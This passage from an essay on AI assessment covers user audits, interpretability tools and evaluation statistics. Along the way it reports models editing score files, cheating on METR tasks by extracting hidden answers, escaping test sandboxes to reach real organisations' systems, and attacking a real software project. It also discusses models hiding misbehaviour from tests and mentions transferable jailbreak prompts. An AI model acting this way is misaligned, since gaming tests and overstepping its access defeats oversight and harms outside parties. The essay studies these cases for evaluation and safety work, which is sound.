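These users were self-selected, taking part because they had come across the fault or heard about it. Many of those who started an investigation were also not typical users. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, found an advertisement linking her name with an arrest record. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher, found that face-analysis software would not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. Both came across these faults by accident, but they had the training to study them properly.

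The 15 cases are also weak evidence of how often users succeed. Shen and colleagues began with cases they already knew and looked for others in the news and on social media, where failed investigations would seldom appear. Some harms are very hard for any one user to notice. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson found that his limit on Apple's credit card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score. He could see this because the couple compared their limits, but a woman living alone would have seen only her own low limit.

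Researchers have since studied user audits more deliberately. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites a series of behavioural studies on why users, alone or together, find harmful behaviour that expert-led audits miss. For *WeAudit* (2025), researchers interviewed 11 users and seven industry practitioners about what help user auditors need. They then built a tool to provide it and had 45 users spend three weeks looking for harmful behaviour in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. An experimenter could measure what users overlook by planting known faults in a model and counting the ones they miss.

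Evidence about pictures transfers only partly to language models. Anyone can see that a program asked for pictures of doctors has drawn only men, but bad legal advice looks much like good advice to someone who isn't a lawyer. Still, people use language models for far more purposes than any test could cover. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) starts from the premise that users routinely meet behaviour nobody saw in testing, because a model has so many more conversations after its release than before.

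Of Shen and colleagues' examples, Tay is the most like a modern chatbot. It was a Microsoft program that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In less than a day, users had it producing racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down. The users discovered a danger that the developers had not foreseen, but they did so by causing the harm themselves.

### Different users see different systems

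In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, pointed out a difficulty with relying on users' experience. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes in part, he described two groups who talk past each other. One group tried a free version of ChatGPT at some point and still laughs at its mistakes. The other pays for the newest agents, which can work on a computer by themselves, and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's voice mode may fumble a very simple question, while the best programming model it sells can spend an hour reorganising all the code of a large program, or find flaws in computer systems and use them to break in.

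Willison adds that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, which gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024 when he wrote. He thinks many people don't realise this because they expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one.

Karpathy gives two reasons why models have improved much faster at programming than at most of what people ask them to do. A training program can automatically check whether code passes its tests and reward the model accordingly, but essays are much harder to grade this way. Business customers also pay more for programming, so AI companies assign more people to it. Someone may therefore pay for the best model, ask it only for recipes and letters, and miss most of the improvement.

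Mollick had noticed a similar gap by December 2023. Almost everyone in his audiences said they had used the free ChatGPT, but hardly anyone had used GPT-4, the better model that OpenAI charged for. In August 2025 he wrote that unless GPT-5 users paid to choose the model and knew which one to choose, they sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that this could change mid-conversation. Such users can accurately describe what happened without knowing which model they were using.

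Asking many users about risk is unreliable when they have all had similar experience. Suppose a thousand people who use the same free chatbot agree that AI could never break into a bank. They are all judging from the same weak system, so their mistakes don't cancel out, and the thousandth opinion adds almost nothing to the first. Programmers have a different bias, because they see models doing what they do best and may expect the same ability in biology or military planning.

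The gap between the two groups tends to widen over time. People who catch a model in a silly mistake may decide that it is a toy and never try its successor, while people who get good results keep practising and learn to get better ones.

This tends to support the idea that knowledge of models is scattered, since neither group sees the whole. But it also means that opinions about a model shouldn't all have the same weight. On the risk of cyber attacks, a security engineer who uses the newest agents every day has much better evidence than someone who talks to the voice mode in the car. Even the engineer sees only the models that companies have chosen to sell, usually with their safeguards in place.

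### Who gathers the observations

Scattered observations become knowledge only if someone collects, checks and acts on them. Shen and colleagues' other cases show how an investigation can fail at each of these steps.

In January 2019, well over a year before the dispute about race, a user pointed out that Twitter's cropping program had cut off the heads of two women in a picture and kept those of two men. Only a handful of people joined the complaint, and nothing happened. Shen and colleagues can't fully explain why the later complaint spread and this one didn't, since the users who made them had similar numbers of followers.

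Guests on Booking.com had difficulty combining what they knew. When they gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything, the site showed a score of 2.5 out of 10. Many guests discovered this independently, but the site gave them no way to talk to each other, so they complained in their hotel reviews. A researcher who had also found it by chance then studied it formally. The guests had been right, and the company eventually lowered the minimum score to 1, though the case attracted little publicity.

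Business owners on Yelp, by contrast, received a great deal of attention for a claim they never proved. From about 2011, they said that Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They could compare notes on a forum, and their claims led to almost 700 lawsuits and wide press coverage. The suits failed, and the attention the claims received had little to do with whether they were true. Others on the forum had suggested that Yelp was filtering out reviews by people who looked like fake customers, which might have produced the same pattern.

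Gathering observations is harder with language models. Everyone on Twitter could see the same cropped picture, but a conversation with a chatbot is private, and the same question may get a different answer the next time. A useful report has to record which model gave the answer, on what date and under what instructions, and Mollick's example of GPT-5 shows that users may not know which model answered them.

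The developer is usually in the best position to combine what users know, because it has records of their conversations and can change the model. Developers sometimes act on complaints, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. But this leaves users depending on a company to look for faults in its own product and to tell others what it finds.

Researchers are working on alternatives. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a community-centred infrastructure for evaluating language models, and *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) is about how people and AI might divide auditing work.

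Open discussion made the Twitter investigation succeed, and users did no harm by posting their test pictures for everyone to see and repeat. But the most dangerous discoveries should not be shared this way. A user who gets working instructions for a poison from a chatbot needs to report them in confidence to someone who knows enough chemistry to tell whether they would work.

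## The claim that assessors must study a model's internals

People who use a model see only its output. A million harmless conversations show how the model responded to a million inputs, but the next input may be unlike any of them. Researchers who study a model's internals want to find out what causes the output. If they can, they may be able to predict what the model would do in situations nobody has tried.

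Suppose a model refuses a thousand requests for help with a cyber attack. It may have recognized that the attack would do harm, or it may only react to certain words it was trained to avoid. The conversations would look the same either way. But if an attacker described the same attack in innocent words, the model's response would depend on which of these caused the refusals, and an assessor who knew the cause could predict that response.

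Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor can't guarantee how a model will behave by asking it any finite number of questions, unless she makes further assumptions. With black-box access, she can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but she can't prove that there is none. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. To test whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently, an auditor can compare its answers across many conversations. With white-box access, she can also check whether the model's activations differ between the two kinds of user. If they don't differ, the model has no way to adjust its answers to the user's politics. In practice she can show only that her own method found no difference, but this is still evidence that she couldn't have got from conversations alone.

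Access to the internals also helps an auditor attack a model. With the weights, she can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer, while someone without them has to guess. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first calculated using a model with public weights and then worked on the closed models too.

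Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the argument to a wider public in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that trying to find out whether a model is deceitful by interacting with it is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you can't rely on it. He wants a "brain scan" for models that would be highly likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses in their safeguards. If it worked, it could settle the dispute between Dalrymple and Alfour over whether a pleasant model is also a good one.

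### Reading an activation with a probe

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. Researchers can record these activations but cannot interpret them until they find out what the numbers correspond to.

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to detect lies. She collects examples in which the model lied and others in which it told the truth, and records an activation from each. A program then searches for weights that separate the two groups. These weights belong to the probe, and fitting them doesn't change the model. To apply the probe, she multiplies each number in an activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant, the bias, to get a score. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability.

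Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the probe has weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5, and the model produces the activation (1, 0.5) when it lies. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73 that the model is lying. If a true answer produces the activation (0, 0.5), the score is −1 and the probability is about 0.27. With a probability threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both answers correctly.

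Now suppose that the researcher got all her examples of lies by asking the model to play a swindler, and all her examples of true answers by asking it plain questions. The first number in the activation may then go up whenever the model plays a character, whether or not it is lying. If so, a model that tells a child a bedtime story in the voice of a pirate would also produce (1, 0.5), and the probe would report a probable lie. A model that falsely tells a programmer it has run her tests isn't playing a character, so it would produce (0, 0.5), and the probe would not flag the lie.

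The researcher wouldn't notice this by testing the probe on more examples of the same kind, because it would get nearly all of them right. She would have to test it on honest role-play and on lies told without role-play. Even if it still worked, some other difference between her lies and her true answers might explain its success. And a probe that does track lying shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it.

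### Features, and changing them

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. It is hard to find what else is there by examining the model's units one by one, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Models represent more concepts than they have units, so some units must be used for more than one concept. With two units, for example, one concept could use the first, another the second, and a third both at once. Someone who watched only the first unit would see it respond to two concepts and could not tell them apart.

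Researchers deal with this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few items in a very long list. Many of these items, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise. Amodei mentions one for music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used another AI model to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

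To test whether a feature has any effect, researchers change it and watch what the model does. Anthropic once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The researcher with the doubtful lie detector could similarly shift the model's activations against the direction her probe had found. If the model then stopped playing characters but kept making false claims about tests, she would know that the probe had been detecting role-play rather than lying.

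### Words the model does not write

The most important recent results come from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to use a particular word later on. They calculated how a tiny change to an activation in the middle of the model would alter the last layer, at that point in the text and at every later point. A table of such rates of change is a Jacobian. They averaged the Jacobians from a thousand texts, because a single text's Jacobian would partly reflect what that text was about. The result is a "Jacobian lens", which translates an activation into a ranked list of words it makes the model more likely to say, whether or not the model ever says them. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that the lens picks out.

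These words might only have reflected a decision the model made elsewhere, without influencing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes how the team checked. They asked Claude to think of a sport without naming it, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", Claude answered six.

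Another experiment shows how much the lens leaves out. The team gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model, and routine skills bypass it. A harmful habit that had become just as automatic might therefore never show up in the lens.

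Anthropic has already used the lens on a safety problem. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the scores. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. This is suggestive, but anyone who read the log could see that the model had changed the file, and "manipulation" is also an ordinary word for handling data. The lens would be more useful where the output looks innocent. In a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code, it showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on coding requests where the output looked unremarkable.

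### What other researchers make of it

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, and his review appears in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory inside the model overwhelming and wants to use the lens on Google's own models. But he expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would use it to come up with explanations for a model's odd behaviour, and would want to confirm them with other methods. If the lens suggested that a model had silently recognised a test, he would become moderately more confident that it had.

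He and two junior researchers also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They reproduced the results on several languages. Swapping a pattern to change what the model reported had a weak effect in the expected direction. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, either because Qwen is less capable or because the researchers had made a mistake.

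Nanda had already disputed the larger hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which he published in May 2025, partly in response to Amodei. He admits that he once held the view he now criticises, that a clever AI could fake its words but could hardly fake its thoughts, so only its thoughts can be trusted. He agrees that words are unreliable, but he argues that people who conclude from this that they must look inside apply a double standard, because the tools for looking inside are also deeply flawed. They introduce errors, and they don't show how much they have missed.

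This matters most when an assessor wants to declare a model safe. Finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence that the model has one, but failing to find one might only mean that the search was incomplete. Nanda asks whether being sure would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. One reader suggested running only the part that researchers understand, which would exclude any undetected mechanism in the rest. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

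Nanda thinks that no current method, whether it examines a model's internals or its behaviour, will meet a very demanding standard of safety, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, for AI far more intelligent than people. For the less powerful systems that come first, he wants a mixture of imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Some of these need no interpretability, such as reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or questioning many copies of it separately to see whether their answers agree. One commenter pointed out that companies work hard to make a model's output sound friendly, so the output of a commercial model may be a worse guide to it than researchers' experiments suggest, and the internals a better one.

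Amodei was more hopeful. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also hopes the research will give his company a commercial advantage, so he is not a neutral source. Still, he thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

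### The pragmatic turn

Late in 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that, after years of trying to reverse-engineer models, it would work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result. The team advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model differently or training a probe, and to try more complicated ones only when those have failed. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited work at Anthropic in which adjusting activations had done better than more complex methods. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a convert to probes, which he called "really boring" but effective.

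*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that this comparison is unfair. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if researchers must show that each method outperforms less demanding external tests, they will keep whatever performs best and drop work that might have led to understanding.

This objection has some merit, because the original case for studying internals was about untested situations. A probe that beats a questionnaire on a thousand known cases is useful, but researchers only know that it works on cases like those, which was also the complaint about the questionnaire. To trust the probe in a new situation, they would need to know why it works. But an explanation that accounts for half of a tiny part of a model doesn't give them that knowledge either, and a good probe can already catch some lies.

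### Doing the work and judging it

All of these methods treat a concept as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so using them requires linear algebra, and the Jacobian lens also requires some calculus. Users also need to program, though less than they used to. Nanda reports that an AI coding agent reproduced the lens fairly well when given the paper. His group needed only 25 texts, where Anthropic had used a thousand. On a much larger version of Qwen, a rough lens took about an hour to compute on eight specialised processors.

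Experimental design was harder to hand over to the agent. The group had to write new questions that Qwen could answer, but not so easily that the answers proved nothing, and had to check that the agent's code did what it claimed. Their work on chains of facts shows why this takes skill. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model presumably gets from champagne to France and then from France to Paris. If researchers swap "France" for another country and the answer changes, they seem to have found an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. But the patterns for France and Paris may resemble each other, so that changing one also changes the other. Anthropic's answer was that swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital in Claude's middle layers. In Qwen, swapping the capital worked better, so Nanda's group couldn't count the experiment as a success.

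People usually learn to notice such things by working with someone who already does. The two junior researchers came from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Amodei thinks much of the work doesn't need much computing power, and he particularly encourages neuroscientists to do it.

By Kahneman and Klein's standard, even an experienced researcher's intuitions about a model's internals deserve only limited trust. She gets clear feedback when a colleague has planted a fault in a model for her to find, but not when she studies a commercial model, because nobody knows the right answer. Practice on planted faults may also prepare her poorly for commercial models. Nanda warns that the training that plants a fault tends to disturb the rest of the model, for example by making it focus on one narrow subject, and this could make the fault unusually easy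 to find.

Judging someone else's study of a model's internals requires less technical expertise than doing one. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory of the brain that inspired Anthropic's experiments, are neuroscientists and didn't build a lens themselves. They discussed the work several times with one of its authors while it was in progress. They pointed out that in people a thought tends to enter awareness all at once or not at all, and that Anthropic had not shown this for Claude. Later analyses found something like it. When the evidence was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space quickly settled on one possibility. Nanda, who can do the technical work, said he did not feel qualified to judge whether the comparison with the brain was sound.

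An official with what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise could decide whether to rely on such a study. She could ask whether the researchers tried their probe on examples from a different source, whether changing the activation changed the behaviour, how often the method raised a false alarm, and whether a simpler test would have worked as well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) would help her find out which problems researchers in the field consider unsolved. She would still need someone else to tell her whether an exploit works, or how many attackers it would help, because the activations don't show either.

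### Who gets to look

Assessors who know how to study a model's internals still need access to them. Nanda's group could repeat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 experiments on Qwen because Qwen's weights are public, but the results don't show whether Anthropic interpreted Opus 4.6 correctly. If assessors must study internals, only the developer's employees and people the developer gives access to can assess a closed model.

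Developers have reasons to keep that group small. White-box access might leak trade secrets or the model itself, and it might expose weaknesses that embarrass the company or make it liable. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that testing from outside carries less risk, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. A model may have a worrying word in its J-space and never act on it.

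Casper and colleagues think auditors could study a model's internals without being given a copy of the weights. The developer could run the auditors' analyses on its own computers and return only the results, or give them a mock model on which to develop their tests before running them on the real one. It could also have them work on its premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear plants. Casper and colleagues consider such access necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient, because auditors may still have reasons to please the company they are auditing.

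## The claim that assessors must be trained in evaluation methods

The researcher whose lie detector responded to role-play may have read the activations correctly. Her mistake was in choosing the examples, and a survey designer with ten years' experience who had never seen a neural network might have noticed it. Specialists in testing conclude that judging a model is a measurement problem, and that people don't learn measurement by chatting with a model or studying its weights.

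Her detector lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designer says it measures. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should learn how to establish construct validity from social scientists. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things such as ideology and democracy, which are much like a model's dangerousness in that nobody can observe them directly and people dispute what they mean.

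### From an idea to a number

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is good at cyber attacks. She begins with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by that. She narrows it to an explicit definition of what she would observe if the model were good at them. For example, given the code of a program with an unknown flaw, the model would find the flaw and show within a day that an attacker could use it. She then builds her instruments, including the tasks, the scoring rules and the software that runs them. She gets measurements only after these three steps.

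Separating the definition from the instruments lets different people criticise each. A hospital's network manager may see that the definition ignores stolen passwords, even if he can't read the scoring program. In Wallach and colleagues' example, a tester wants to count text that demeans social groups, so she looks for known patterns, such as comparing people to animals. People with disabilities might tell her that she has missed a common one, calling them "inspirational". Ordinary users therefore have a role in this account, but mostly in debating what to measure.

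According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a test. This can produce flawed tests. On some tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, models' scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which should make no difference to anyone who can reason about numbers.

Social scientists can catch such faults by checking whether a test's results agree with those of established tests of the same thing, differ from those of tests of other things, and predict anything outside the test. If a cyber test ranked models exactly as a test of following long instructions did, the tester would suspect that both measured instruction-following. She would trust the cyber test more if the models that scored highest on it later found the most flaws in real software.

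### Choosing the tasks

Even with a good definition, a tester has many decisions to make. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists the setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the metric and the scoring method. A model that gives useless advice in a single reply might give good advice after an hour of follow-up questions, so allowing only one reply can affect the test result.

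The European Commission's AI Office held a series of workshops on which tests are worth demanding from developers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science* that came out of the workshops, names four qualities of a useful evaluation. The evaluation should be realistic, with the messy systems and missing information that an attacker would face. It should be sensitive enough to register a change in the model's performance, which it can't do if all models get full marks or all get zero. It should also be specific to the risk in question and rigorous, meaning valid, reliable and in line with technical standards.

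These qualities cost money, and a test seldom has all of them. Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the code where the researchers planted a flaw, which is cheap but unrealistic. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and it covers more stages of an attack, so the tester can see where the model gets stuck. But the tester has to set up several systems and make them work together. CyberGym covers the most flaws and the widest variety, and appears to cost the most to run.

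They suggest starting with the simpler test, in which the model is shown the faulty lines of code. A model that can't exploit the flaw then is unlikely to do so in a real program, where it would have to find those lines first. If it succeeds, the tester has learned little about the real risk and should move on to a harder test. But this reasoning depends on the failure reflecting the model's ability, and a model can also fail because the tester handled it badly.

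### Getting the model's best work

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 cyber tasks with a plain prompt, and the model solves 40. A colleague gives the same model the same tasks but lets it run its code, see the error messages and try again, and has it keep notes during long tasks. It solves 65. The model's weights are the same in both trials, so the difference comes from elicitation.

For most questions about risk, 65 is the better estimate, because a serious attacker would also give the model tools. But it is still only a lower limit, since a third tester might get 80 and nobody can prove that no further improvement is possible. This matters most when a company wants to use a low score as evidence of safety. If the company had promised extra safeguards for any model that solved more than half the tasks, only the second tester's result would trigger them.

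Heavy users have part of this skill, but they usually stop when the work is good enough for them. An evaluator has to keep going until several approaches have stopped helping, and record what she tried so others can judge whether she stopped too early.

### Scoring and reading the transcripts

A program can check whether code written by a model triggers a flaw, but a person has to judge the model's advice to someone stealing hospital records on how to avoid detection. The tester must then choose the judges and write guidelines for them, with examples and counterexamples. Wallach and colleagues also recommend a trial run to find out where the judges disagree. Specialists may be better judges than people hired by the hour, but they cost more, and a few specialists can all miss the same thing.

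She should also read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. Of the 60 tasks that the model failed with plain prompting, she might find that eight ended when the testing software crashed and that the model refused another five. Those 13 failures aren't evidence about its skill. She might also find that the model got three of its 40 successes by finding the answer in a file she had forgotten to remove. If she read only the failures, she would find the errors that made the score too low but miss those that made it too high.

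### How much could be luck

A different set of 100 tasks would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates the size of this variation. For a proportion p of n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives √(0.40 × 0.60/100) ≈ 0.049 with plain prompting and √(0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 0.048 with the better tools, or about 5 percentage points for each score.

To find the standard error of the difference between the scores, the tester squares the two scores' standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 7 points. The testers' skill made a difference of 25 points, more than three and a half times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that size less than once in a thousand trials.

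Because both testers used the same tasks, she can improve on this by comparing the results task by task. If the model solved 30 tasks only with the tools and 5 only without them, the standard error of the difference is √(35 − 25²/100)/100, or about 5.4 points.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks were 20 flaws in five slightly different versions each, and the model always solved all five versions or none, she would have only 20 independent results, and the standard error of each score would rise to about 11 points. A larger test also wouldn't fix poor elicitation. With 10,000 tasks and plain prompting, the standard error would fall to half a point, but the score would probably still be about 40, far below what an attacker with better tools could get.

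Finally, the assessor has to state the limits of the result. The model solved 65% of these tasks with these tools in the time allowed. This doesn't show that it would try to break into hospitals, or that it could break into 65% of them, since most hospitals employ someone to prevent that.

### A number that its own makers reject

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, where length is the estimated time the task takes a person. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is not how long the model can run. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 162 minutes and put the true value between 75 and 350 minutes. That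 range is wide, but METR could use it to judge that the model was roughly in line with the trend.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it decided to treat the attempts that involved cheating.

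| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that nobody would trust, since it shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

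How METR counts cheating slightly changes what it measures. If it counts cheating as failure, it may underrate the model, which could perhaps have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for exploiting bugs that exist only in the test, though someone worried about cyber attacks might be interested in that ability, because hackers look for unintended ways into systems. An evaluator has to decide which of these she wants to measure, and she can't use statistics to make that choice. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got different figures from the same model.

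METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it assessed the risk using the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies on OpenAI's own numbers and on the assumption that progress had not suddenly jumped.

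METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR adds that a test before release can't settle whether such a model behaves better or is hiding its misbehavior, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

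### Running a test without harming outsiders

An evaluator also has to keep the test from hurting uninvolved people. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

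Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. At least at first, the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped when it realised this. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the difference, since these were three separate accidents and not a controlled comparison.

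SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* separates the two kinds of failure. At Hugging Face, the models had got out through a flaw nobody knew about, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection somebody had left open. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have caught the open connection by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the test, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. A careful laboratory manager does these things by habit, but a person could understand Claude's character or its activations better than anyone and still not think to check the network.

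Reading the transcripts afterwards was also hard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found these transcripts while collecting files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how often the process would miss an incident. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting several hundred made-up incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude catches.

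Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google, like Anthropic, disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Lahav also co-wrote the *Science* article on the four qualities of a good evaluation, so knowing what makes a good evaluation evidently doesn't guarantee setting one up correctly. METR wrote in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

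Cutting every connection would be safer, but it would make some tests less realistic. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have both argued that controlled internet access may be the best way to measure some models' hacking ability. The institute allowed such access in a test in July. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, though investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often the models that people can buy would take such actions.

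The follow-up to that test shows how evaluators can get evidence from an accident. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run many times from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13% under similar conditions. These results suggest that the behaviour was not a fluke and that Mythos 5 was more inclined to it than the others. But the 83% applies only to replays from that point, and is little evidence of how often Mythos 5 would reach that point by itself.

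In October, three American agencies responsible for technical standards, intelligence and cyber defence (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice for people who train and test powerful agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The agencies advise testers to give an agent only the access its task requires, state clearly what is out of bounds, and assume that the agent will often find and exploit their mistakes. They also advise testers to record near-misses, in which an agent nearly broke the limits on its task.

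### Whether the methods are good enough to teach

A sceptic may question the value of training evaluators when evaluators disagree on how to do the job. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 such companies, told him that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must find ways to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research nonprofit Transluce, replied that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. His group had found that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and he said that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

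Governments also have doubts about evaluation methods. In May 2026, security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). TinyFish, a company newsletter, quotes their advice that, until evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". Some evaluators criticise their own field too. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

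Evaluators can answer that an untrained assessor faces the same difficulties and is less likely to notice them. A user who watched GPT-5.6 Sol finish a long task would probably have been impressed, and a programmer who only counted the finished tasks would have reported a horizon of over 270 hours. METR's training let it recognize that this figure was worthless. That advantage is real but limited, because METR could not produce a sound figure to replace it.

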